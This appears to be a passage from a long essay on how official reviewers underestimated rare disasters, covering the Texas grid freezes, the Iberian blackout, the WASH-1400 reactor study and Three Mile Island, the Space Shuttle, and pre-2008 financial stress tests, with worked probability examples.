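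| Years without the event | Rule of thumb, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | unusable | 63% a year |
| 15 | 20% a year | 18% a year |
| 40 | 7.5% a year | 7.2% a year |
| 300 | 1% a year | 1% a year |

Forty years without a disaster therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of about 1 in 13. ERCOT's outage record covered three winters, and three winters without a disaster rule out almost no level of risk. Officials would need about 7,500 years without a disaster to show from the record alone that its yearly risk is below about 1 in 2,500, the lowest band of the British risk register.

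Cold forced power cuts in Texas in 1989 and again in 2011. That is two events in the 41 years from 1980 to 2020, or about one every 20 years. With two events in n years, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 6.3/n, which here is 15%. Even at 1 in 20 a year, the chance of another event within ten years was about 40%.

If winters vary at random around an unchanging climate, the chance that the worst of the next m winters will be worse than any of the past n is m/(n + m). A planner who assumes that no winter will be worse than the worst of the past 15 therefore has a 40% chance of being proved wrong within ten years.

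These are upper bounds, so the true risk may be much lower, and a reviewer with other evidence, such as a physical limit or records from similar places, can defend a lower figure. The formula also assumes that the odds stay the same, and in Texas they may not have. FERC and NERC cite a study linking the 2021 storm to changes in the Arctic that are likely to keep producing severe winter weather.

### Advice that stayed voluntary

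In August 2011, six months after that year's freeze, federal and regional investigators published 26 recommendations on electricity. They advised plant owners to inspect insulation and heating cables, put up windbreaks and train their staff every year. They also advised owners who were building or modifying a plant to consider designing it for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city. They advised grid operators to get realistic forecasts of what each plant could produce in severe cold.

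Owners asked who would pay. Commenting on a proposed federal standard, one respondent warned that the cost would not be insignificant and that "it may be another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude". Others wanted the companies that run electricity markets to account for the expense in their rules. The recommendations stayed voluntary. After the 2021 storm, more than 40% of owners and operators in the regions where freezing was the main problem told investigators that they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from NERC's winter guideline.

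The loss estimates did not support the cost objection, though it was a reasonable one to raise. Dallas Fed analysts valued the electricity that customers went without in 2021 at $4.3 billion, leaving out deaths and most other damage. If such a storm comes once in ten years, it is worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent that loss. At the respondent's estimate of once in thirty years, the figure is still about $140 million a year. A storm with a 1-in-30 yearly risk also has a 29% chance of happening within ten years, so the low yearly risk was a weak reason to wait.

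Texas required plants to have winter plans but set no minimum content and no deadline. About 82% of the companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one plant fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the whole region the storm hit, 81% of freeze-related failures happened at temperatures above the lowest the owner had said the plant could handle. An assessment with a colder scenario would therefore still have been wrong if it had relied on those stated limits.

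Much of the trouble came from small parts such as sensing lines, the thin water-filled tubes that plants use to measure pressure. When the water freezes, the control system gets a false reading and may shut the plant down. The investigators found that protecting these lines, other instruments and wind turbine blades could have reduced the affected capacity in Texas by 67%.

After a near miss in January 2018, federal staff recommended mandatory rules. FERC approved the first of these in 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. Owners must now have a plan that includes freeze protection and yearly inspections, but the 2021 rules did not require them to install any particular protection. The investigators recommended closing that gap and letting owners recover the cost.

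### What ERCOT changed

In its first winter assessment after the storm, ERCOT (2021) raised expected peak demand to 62,001 MW, and the reserve margin fell from 50.3% to 43.3%, as S&P Global (2021) reported. But the highest demand in any of the new scenarios was 72,772 MW, still about 4,000 MW below what demand would have reached during the storm without the blackouts.

A year later, ERCOT (2022) based its forecast on average weather from 2007 to 2021, a period that includes the storm, and added more low-probability, high-impact scenarios. Expected demand was now 67,398 MW, slightly more than the level ERCOT had called extreme two years earlier, although new customers such as cryptocurrency miners account for part of the rise in expected demand. The 2020 assessment had left out the combination of high demand, plant failures and low wind, which ERCOT now acknowledged could leave the grid 9,000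 MW or more short, according to MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable* (2022).

### A different kind of failure: Spain in 2025

A longer record and a colder scenario would not have helped reviewers foresee the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. An assessment like ERCOT's compares megawatts of supply with megawatts of demand, but the Iberian grid failed because its voltage rose out of control. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, called it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. According to ENTSO-E's summary of the final report, its expert panel found a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants that disconnected. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian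 blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Seasonal reviews can cover voltage, and both of ERCOT's neighbours included it in their studies for the winter of 2020–21. But a reviewer who relied on past blackouts would have found no case of this kind in Europe, and by the 3/n rule even 40 years without one is consistent with a yearly risk of 7%.

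## Treating safeguards as independent and the analysis as certain: nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

An accident-free record sets only a loose upper limit on a risk, so engineers who want to show that the risk is much lower have to calculate it from how likely the machine's parts are to fail. American nuclear regulators faced this problem in the early 1970s. The country's commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year.

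According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to judge how likely such an accident was. It called the probability "exceedingly low", around 1 in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

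By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed tools for calculating such odds. Some AEC officials wanted to use them to prove to the public that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of a study that took three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the study that October. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

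### How the team reached a small number

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system, such as emergency pumps that deliver no water, to the combinations of stuck valves, dead motors and human mistakes that could have caused it. Engineers often have failure records for valves and motors even when the whole system has never failed, so they can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

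Suppose, using invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the building meant to contain the radioactivity fails 1 time in 100. Each safeguard divides the risk by 100, so the chance of a melt is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a melt with a large release is 1 in 10 million.

The rule behind the multiplication is

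P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second term is the chance that the pumps fail after the pipe has broken, amid the resulting heat, steam and confusion. An analyst who uses the pumps' ordinary failure rate for this term assumes the two failures are independent, meaning the break doesn't make pump failure more likely.

Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths and added up the probabilities of those that mattered. It combined the radioactive releases with weather records and census data to estimate deaths. The worst accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range for a core melt of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

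### The comparison with lightning

Most readers saw only the executive summary, where the team compared 100 reactors with everyday dangers:

| Cause of death | A person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The team added that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. A few pages on, it gave the chance of a core melt somewhere among those reactors as 1 in 200 a year, which works out at 14% over 30 years. The figures are compatible, because the team expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant, but the meteorite comparison would not have led readers to expect a meltdown to be that likely.

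The comparison also counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the team predicted 170 extra cancers a year, or several thousand over a few decades. The team explained in a footnote that it had no comparable data on the delayed effects of fires or explosions. That is a fair reason to omit delayed deaths, but it meant the chart shown to the public left out most of the harm from a large accident.

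Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the summary "generally soothing" in tone and said it described the study poorly. They praised the study's method, but one of their main complaints was its treatment of safeguards that fail together.

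### Safeguards that fail together

Reactors can suffer common-cause failures too, like the one the cold set off in Texas. In the simplest model, each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. With n safeguards, the chance that all fail is

βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and a tenth of the failures are shared, the results are:

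| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

An analyst who assumes the safeguards are independent underestimates the risk by a factor of eleven with two safeguards and by a factor of a thousand with three. The third safeguard barely lowers the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To reduce it, engineers have to make the safeguards less alike, for example by putting their cables in different rooms or using different power sources.

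Shared causes can also remove the warnings that precede an accident. Lewis and colleagues imagined an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. For every such accident, operators would see the first two safeguards fail and the third hold about a hundred times, and could learn from those warnings. The committee put the number of warnings far higher, apparently because it counted occasions when the first two safeguards might fail as occasions when they did. If one event can disable all three safeguards, operators may get no warning.

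The fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, seven months before the study came out, was this kind of event. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam sealing around electrical cables. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so the fire disabled systems that were meant to back one another up. Seven of the eleven relief valves that kept the reactor at low pressure failed early. After five and a half hours the other four failed, leaving only a small pump that was never meant for the job to replace the water boiling away. Workers repaired the valves in time.

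In an appendix added to the final version, Rasmussen's team put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300. The last four valves had failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out, but the team treated their failure time as random and so calculated a 63% chance that they would fail sooner than they did. Lewis and colleagues compared the method to observing a car that went 250 miles on a tank of petrol and concluding that it had a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

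The fire's contribution to the total risk depends heavily on that 1 in 300. One such fire in about 200 reactor-years, with a 1 in 300 chance of a melt each time, adds a melt risk of 1 in 60,000 per reactor-year, a third of the study's figure for all causes. If the chance was really 1 in 30, fires alone would be more than three times as likely to cause a melt as everything the team had counted. Lewis and colleagues declined to choose between such estimates, but were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the team had concluded.

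Where the team did allow for shared causes, the result could depend on an arbitrary choice. In one calculation, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. If the rods failed independently, the chance was about 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures involved all three rods, it was about 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two numbers (the square root of their product) and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is about 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the committee wrote.

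Better evidence existed by 1978. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system inoperable, one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. If tests are monthly, a broken system goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. With that failure record, the system would be unavailable about once in every 17,000 times a reactor needed it, four to five times the rate in the study.

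### The withdrawal in January 1979

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Shared causes of failure pushed the real risk up, but the study team had also made pessimistic assumptions to suit regulators and had given operators little credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry. The committee was sure only that the uncertainty factor of five was too small. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

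The industry drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same evidence. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., argued that the team's average was most likely twelve times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It agreed with the committee that the error bars were too small, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commissioners also said in the statement, which NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, that they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They wanted staff to use the method more often to compare one accident path with another, but to stop using its probabilities as the main basis for any decision. Four days later Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor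 Safety Study*, urged his fellow commissioners to explain publicly on what basis they licensed reactors, and expected the explanation to rely heavily on the safety record.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, feared the system was overfilling, and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Inspections in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted. Most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant.

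The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone. Multiplying the chance of a stuck valve by the chance of pump failure would have missed this accident, because the pumps worked. The operators cut them back because the leak produced a misleading water level, so the stuck valve made the operators' error more likely.

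Yet Rasmussen's team had considered accidents of this type. It had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and had found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings. A year earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the pumps. The reactor was at 9% power and suffered no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, wrote more than a year before Three Mile Island that damage to the fuel was possible, "perhaps probable", if the same thing happened at full power. Neither the company nor the NRC alerted the plants' owners.

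So the public learned the study's overall figure, which was its least reliable part, and the regulator neglected the most useful part. According to the NRC's historian, the accident revived interest in the method two months after the NRC's statement had seemed to end it. By 1982 the agency's chairman was calling the method important to licensing and inspection.

Three Mile Island was evidence against the study's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, though one accident cannot settle the matter. American plants had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in that time was 2% at the study's estimate, about 10% at the top of its range (1 in 4,000), and 33% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The accident was therefore about 17 times as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at the study's estimate. The president's commission said that, on the study's own numbers, such an accident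 "should have been expected" by 1979. That can be true of the leak, but those numbers made a melt by then unlikely.

### Predicted and observed core melts

After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, several researchers compared calculated risks with the worldwide accident record. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four meltdowns with major releases in about 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is a risk of 1 in 3,625 per reactor-year, which they rounded down to 1 in 5,000. Adding Three Mile Island makes five meltdowns, or 1 in 2,900, about seven times the earlier study's figure.

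A single tsunami caused the three melts at Fukushima, so treating all five melts as independent repeats the reactor analysts' mistake. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts in 14,500 reactor-years is about 0.7. The chance of five or more independent melts is then about 0.1%, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, making three in all, the record still suggests that the worldwide risk was higher than the study's figure, but much less strongly.

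In 2014, the economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque objected to the assumption of independence. Using a model that gives recent years more weight, they found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. Such a large change after one accident shows that a few events cannot determine the risk precisely.

The world's record is also a poor test of an American study. Rasmussen's team examined two American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building. The United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so the American record doesn't refute the study. But a risk of 1 in 2,000 also fits that record well, so it doesn't confirm the study either.

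Defenders of reactor risk studies add that owners have improved their plants after each accident, so old accidents overstate today's risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, replies that the studies assume plants follow every safety rule and have no design faults, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year. Both could be right, and the net effect is hard to estimate from so few core melts.

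### The chance that the argument is wrong

Lewis and colleagues had written down the general remedy in 1978. If several models of a system might be correct, the probability of failure is an average over all of them, in which each model counts according to the chance that it is right:

P = Σ P(M) Q(M)

Here P(M) is the failure probability under model M, and Q(M) is the chance that M is the right model. The list of models has to be complete, which is rarely possible. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, avoided that difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) by using only two cases. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument for its low probability is sound, then

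P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The last product is the contribution of argument error, the chance that the reasoning or model behind an estimate is itself wrong. Suppose an expert puts a disaster at 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the disaster is 1% likely in that case, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The resulting probability is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the expert's figure of 1 in a billion. It would still be 1 in 100,000 if the expert had said 1 in a trillion.

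Rasmussen's team put the yearly chance of its worst accident, the one with 3,300 deaths, at 1 in a billion. If the analysis were wrong, a 1% yearly chance would still be far too high for a reactor. But if the chance were then 1 in 10,000, and the analysis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the total would rise to 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the team's estimate. The team described the chance of error in words, writing that its systematic approach made it "unlikely that an accident was overlooked" that would significantly change the risk. That may have been true, but the estimate of 1 in a billion holds only if "unlikely" means something like 1 in a million.

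Overestimating a small risk matters much less than underestimating it, because a small risk can't fall far before it reaches zero. Suppose the core-melt figure of 1 in 20,000 has a 90% chance of being right. If the true figure is otherwise 1 in 1,000, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 6,900. If it is otherwise twelve times lower than the study's figure, as the industry's consultants thought likely, the overall risk falls only to about 1 in 22,000.

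The formula is a poor way to produce a new official estimate, because nobody knows P(not A) or P(X|not A), and a critic can choose values that make any danger look serious. Even if the argument fails, other evidence may show that the disaster is very unlikely. The formula is better at showing when a reviewer has claimed more precision than the analysis can support. The NRC itself adopted a limit of that kind in a 1990 follow-up study of five plants, advising caution about any core-damage figure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties. Since 1975 its analysts had discovered new kinds of failure, including some that linked supposedly separate systems.

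### The Space Shuttle

NASA had helped to develop the methods that Rasmussen borrowed, but its managers' estimate for the Space Shuttle did not reflect them. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

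The joint that failed had two rubber rings, the second as a backup to the first, but the unusually cold weather on the morning of the launch stiffened both. NASA had known since 1982 that the backup might not seal once the pressure of ignition bent the joint, and had stopped classing the joint as redundant. Hot gas had also eroded rings on earlier flights. When the damage reached a third of the way through a ring, managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. In the formula, this was evidence that A was false.

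NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003:

| Claimed chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

The observed rate of loss was 1 in 67.5 flights. NASA changed the shuttle after each loss, so the flights were not all equally risky, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make the managers' figure plausible.

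The history of other rockets provided a better estimate before 1986. NASA's range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, had studied nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that a rate slightly below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

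## Testing each bank alone: official views of the financial system before 2008

Reactor analysts underestimated risk when they treated safeguards as independent even though one event could disable several. Officials who reviewed the financial system before 2008 faced the same problem, and also had to consider how banks react to losses. A bank that has lost money often sells assets to repair its finances, and if many banks sell at once, prices fall and they all lose more. Most official reviewers examined banks and risks one at a time, so their results left out these further losses.

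Their optimism was based largely on a change in lending. American lenders had once kept the mortgages they made. By the 2000s they were selling many of them to firms that pooled thousands of loans and issued bonds backed by the borrowers' repayments, a practice called securitisation. Banks also bought credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In theory, both moved the risk of default from a few banks to many investors, each of whom could absorb a small loss.

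### Official statements in 2006 and 2007

When the International Monetary Fund (IMF) released the April 2006 edition of its twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report*, officials called the near-term outlook "as good as it gets", according to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006). The IMF's executive directors, who represent its member governments, had discussed the report two weeks earlier. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006) records that they agreed spreading credit risk had made the financial system "more resilient and stable". They also noted that the markets for trading this risk had grown up in easy conditions, that no severe downturn had tested them, and that supervisors had too little information to track where the risk went. This lack of information undermines their main claim, since nobody could be sure the risk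 was widely spread without knowing who held it.

By early 2007, growing numbers of subprime borrowers, who have poor or short credit histories, were falling behind on their mortgages. On 28 March Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effect on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". On 17 May he said the Fed did not expect "significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy or the financial system.

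IMF staff were a little more worried. In April, the IMF's *Press points for Chapter 1* (2007) described the subprime market as deteriorating faster than expected and warned that the trouble "could yet spread". But the trade newspaper American Banker's *IMF Subprime Hit Unlikely to Spread* quoted the staff's judgement that "major dislocation still appears to be a low-probability event". In July, the IMF's *Financial Market Update* (2007) said that risks had evolved "largely as foreseen" and that the biggest institutions had strengthened their capital. Capital is what a company owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before lenders suffer any.

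The same month, IMF staff finished their yearly review of the United States. They thought a soft landing was most likely for the economy and found the main commercial and investment banks "in a sound financial position", as quoted in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). This was the first yearly review in which the staff analysed subprime lending, more than six months after its problems had surfaced. Between 2004 and 2007 they had repeatedly asked to do a full assessment of the American financial sector, but the US government had not agreed. In August 2007 the European Central Bank had to inject €95 billion into the money markets, where banks lend to one another.

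### A stress test from Lehman Brothers

A stress test estimates the losses from an assumed bad turn of events. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2007) concluded that weakness in subprime lending was "not likely to pose a serious systemic threat", relying on a stress test by Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt 17 months after the report.

Firms that issued mortgage bonds divided them into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top one, rated AAA, lost nothing until all the others were exhausted. Lehman's analysts studied subprime loans made between 1999 and 2005, estimated the losses on them under different paths for house prices over five years, and worked out how much of each tranche investors would lose:

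| Rating | Share of 2006 deals | Prices fall 12% a year | Fall 8% a year | Fall 4% a year | Stay flat | Rise 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 10.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 4.5% | 79% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BBB | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 32% | 0% |
| BB | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The staff expected limited losses because nearly 90% of a typical subprime deal was rated A or better. Investors held about $824 billion of securitised subprime mortgages, of which roughly $86 billion was rated below A or unrated. A year later, the IMF estimated that losses across the financial sector could reach $1 trillion. That is more than ten times the $86 billion, though the estimate covered much more than subprime bonds.

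Lehman's house-price scenarios covered the fall that eventually happened. They included falls of 4% and 8% a year for five years, which add up to 18% and 34%. American house prices fell by between a quarter and a third from their 2006 peak, depending on the index. The staff also overlooked one of the table's results. They wrote that BBB tranches would begin to lose money only once prices fell by 4% a year, but the table shows them losing about a third of their value if prices merely stopped rising.

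One weakness was that the analysts left out loans made in 2006. In the same chapter, the IMF staff noted that recent loans, especially those from 2006, were going bad faster than loans from any earlier year, and that lenders had relaxed their standards while house prices were rising. Defaults on the older loans were therefore a poor guide to defaults on the newer ones.

The test also covered only the losses from defaults, not the price investors would get if many had to sell at once. IMF staff were aware of this danger and warned in the summary of the same report that institutions acting sensibly on their own could together build up positions that ended in "a disorderly correction". They judged that no single risk they had identified threatened financial stability. That may have been true, but they did not calculate what would happen if several of these risks struck together.

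### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were privately owned companies that Congress had chartered to support home lending. They bought mortgages from lenders and either kept them or guaranteed them for other investors. By the end of 2003 the two held about a fifth of the $7.7 trillion American home mortgage market. Investors assumed the government would rescue either company if it got into trouble, although the law required both to state that the government did not back their debts.

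The basic rule required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold very little capital, $2.50 for every $100 of assets and 45 cents for every $100 of most guarantees. In 1992 Congress gave their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), until December 1994 to add a requirement based on a stress test. OFHEO issued its final rule in September 2001 and amended it in early 2002.

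OFHEO's test covered ten years. It assumed that interest rates rose or fell by up to six percentage points and stayed there, while borrowers across the country defaulted as badly as in the worst region on record. For that region, OFHEO used the losses on mortgages made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. Each company needed enough capital to survive every quarter of the ten years, plus 30% for management and operating failures. The law also required the test to assume that the companies did no new business during the stress period, according to CBO (2003), the Congressional Budget Office's letter to the Senate banking committee. The test could not show a regulator what would happen to house prices if the two biggest buyers of mortgages withdrew from the market.

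Both companies passed the first test. OFHEO (2002) calculated that Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion in capital and had $26.3 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion and had $21.4 billion. OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, called the test "a success" (OFHEO, 2002).

### One chance in 500,000

Fannie Mae commissioned Joseph Stiglitz, who had won the Nobel prize in economics a few months earlier, and two other economists to estimate how unlikely the test's scenario was. In *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002) reasoned that a company with enough capital to survive the scenario must have a lower chance of failing than the chance of a shock at least as severe. They put the chance of such a shock well below 1 in 500,000 and called the risk to the government "effectively zero". On that estimate, guaranteeing $1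 trillion of the companies' debt would cost taxpayers an expected $2 million.

To estimate the probability, they simulated three million possible futures from past interest rates and counted how many were as severe as the scenario. The counts below are for the version of the scenario in which rates fall. The simulations in the middle column start from conditions in 2000, and those in the last column start from every point in their data.

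| Conditions | Starting from 2000 | All starting points |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-year interest rate falls as far as in the test | 65 | 49,777 |
| It also stays down for nine more years | 18 | 29,709 |
| Other interest rates also follow the test's pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgage losses also match the test for ten years | 0 | 0 |

Across all starting points, a large and lasting fall in interest rates was not rare, appearing in about 1 simulation in 100. The count dropped to zero only when the economists also required rates on loans of other lengths to match the test's pattern to within 10%. That condition made the scenario much rarer but not necessarily harder to survive.

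The reasoning fails at this step because a company that could survive a shock combining extreme interest rates with heavy mortgage losses could still fail if mortgage losses were heavier than in the test, even if interest rates hardly moved. The method would not count that case as severe, because interest rates did not move as they did in the test. The probability of the test scenario is therefore not an upper limit on the probability of failure. In a foreword to the paper, Fannie Mae executive Arne Christenson wrote that the rarer the scenario, the more likely the company's capital was adequate. That would be true only if rarer scenarios were always harsher.

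The economists had monthly interest rates from 1958, but only annual figures for the companies' mortgage losses, beginning in 1983. They rejected the bell-shaped normal distribution for interest rates because very large changes are more common than it predicts, but used it for losses, where they had so few observations.

Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They described their figure as an upper bound, not a best estimate, said that the data on losses were thin, and warned that the historical record might not reflect the chance of another Great Depression. They also noted that White House budget officials had simulated a ten-year depression in the early 1990s and put the chance of either company failing "close to zero". They argued that even if their own estimate were ten times too low, the expected cost would still be modest. But tenfold is a small allowance for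 error in a figure like this. If the reasoning had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the companies had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in that case, the expected cost would be about $100 million, fifty times their figure.

OFHEO considered the consequences of failure more carefully, but reached a similar verdict on its likelihood. *Systemic Risk*, published on 4 February 2003, called the chance of either company failing or contributing to a financial crisis "remote", but gave no number. In the same summary, officials acknowledged that severe difficulties at one of them "could cause disruptions to the housing market and financial system". They described several hypothetical crises, including some that began at the companies themselves. OFHEO therefore considered the right scenario but judged it very unlikely, partly because of its own supervision and stress test.

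In July 2008 OFHEO's director, James Lockhart, still described Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as adequately capitalised. On 7 September the government took control of them. The Treasury put in about $190 billion and has since received more than that in dividends. Because the companies had met the regulator's capital standard, the assumption that they held enough capital can't explain why the 2002 estimate was so far off. Stiglitz and colleagues had expected a severe housing slump only after a substantial economic shock, but in 2007 and 2008 the housing slump came first and helped cause the shock.

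### When every bank sells

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its lenders or regulator will not accept assets of more than 20 times its capital. It then loses 2 on bad mortgages.

| | Start | After losing 2 | After selling 38 | After prices drop 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 98 | 60 | 58.2 |
| Capital | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Assets divided by capital | 20 | 32.7 | 20 | 48.5 |

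A capital of 3 supports assets of only 60, so the bank sells 38 and uses the money to repay debt. In general, a bank that starts at a ratio of k and wants to return to it must sell

(k − 1) × loss

which at 20-to-1 means selling 19 for every 1 it loses. If every bank has had the same loss and sells the same kind of asset, the price drops. A 3% drop costs this bank another 1.8 on the 60 it kept, almost as much as it lost on the mortgages. It must now shrink to assets of 24, which means selling 34.2 more into a falling market.

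Those figures are correct only if the bank sold its 38 before the price dropped. If it sold at the lower price, it lost another 1.14 and has 0.06 of capital left.

A regulator who tests this bank alone sees a loss of 2 that leaves capital of 3, and passes it. The bank would still be solvent if the loss doubled to 4. That test is reasonable if only one bank is in trouble, because a large market can absorb the sale of 38 with little effect on the price. When everyone sells, how far prices fall depends on whether there are buyers who have not borrowed heavily, such as pension funds. The IMF's directors had called this question untested in 2006. A regulator who assumes there will be plenty of such buyers can leave out forced selling, but should state that assumption, because a bank's survival may depend on it.

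The evaluation office found that the stress tests in the IMF's assessments of national financial systems usually omitted these second-round losses, as well as sudden shortages of cash. The omissions mattered in Iceland, where banks relied on borrowing abroad and their assets had grown from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In August 2008 IMF staff wrote that stress tests "suggest that the system is resilient", though in another report that month they warned that a long shortage of foreign funding could cause severe financial strain. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October, after foreign lending dried up.

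### What the IMF's evaluators found

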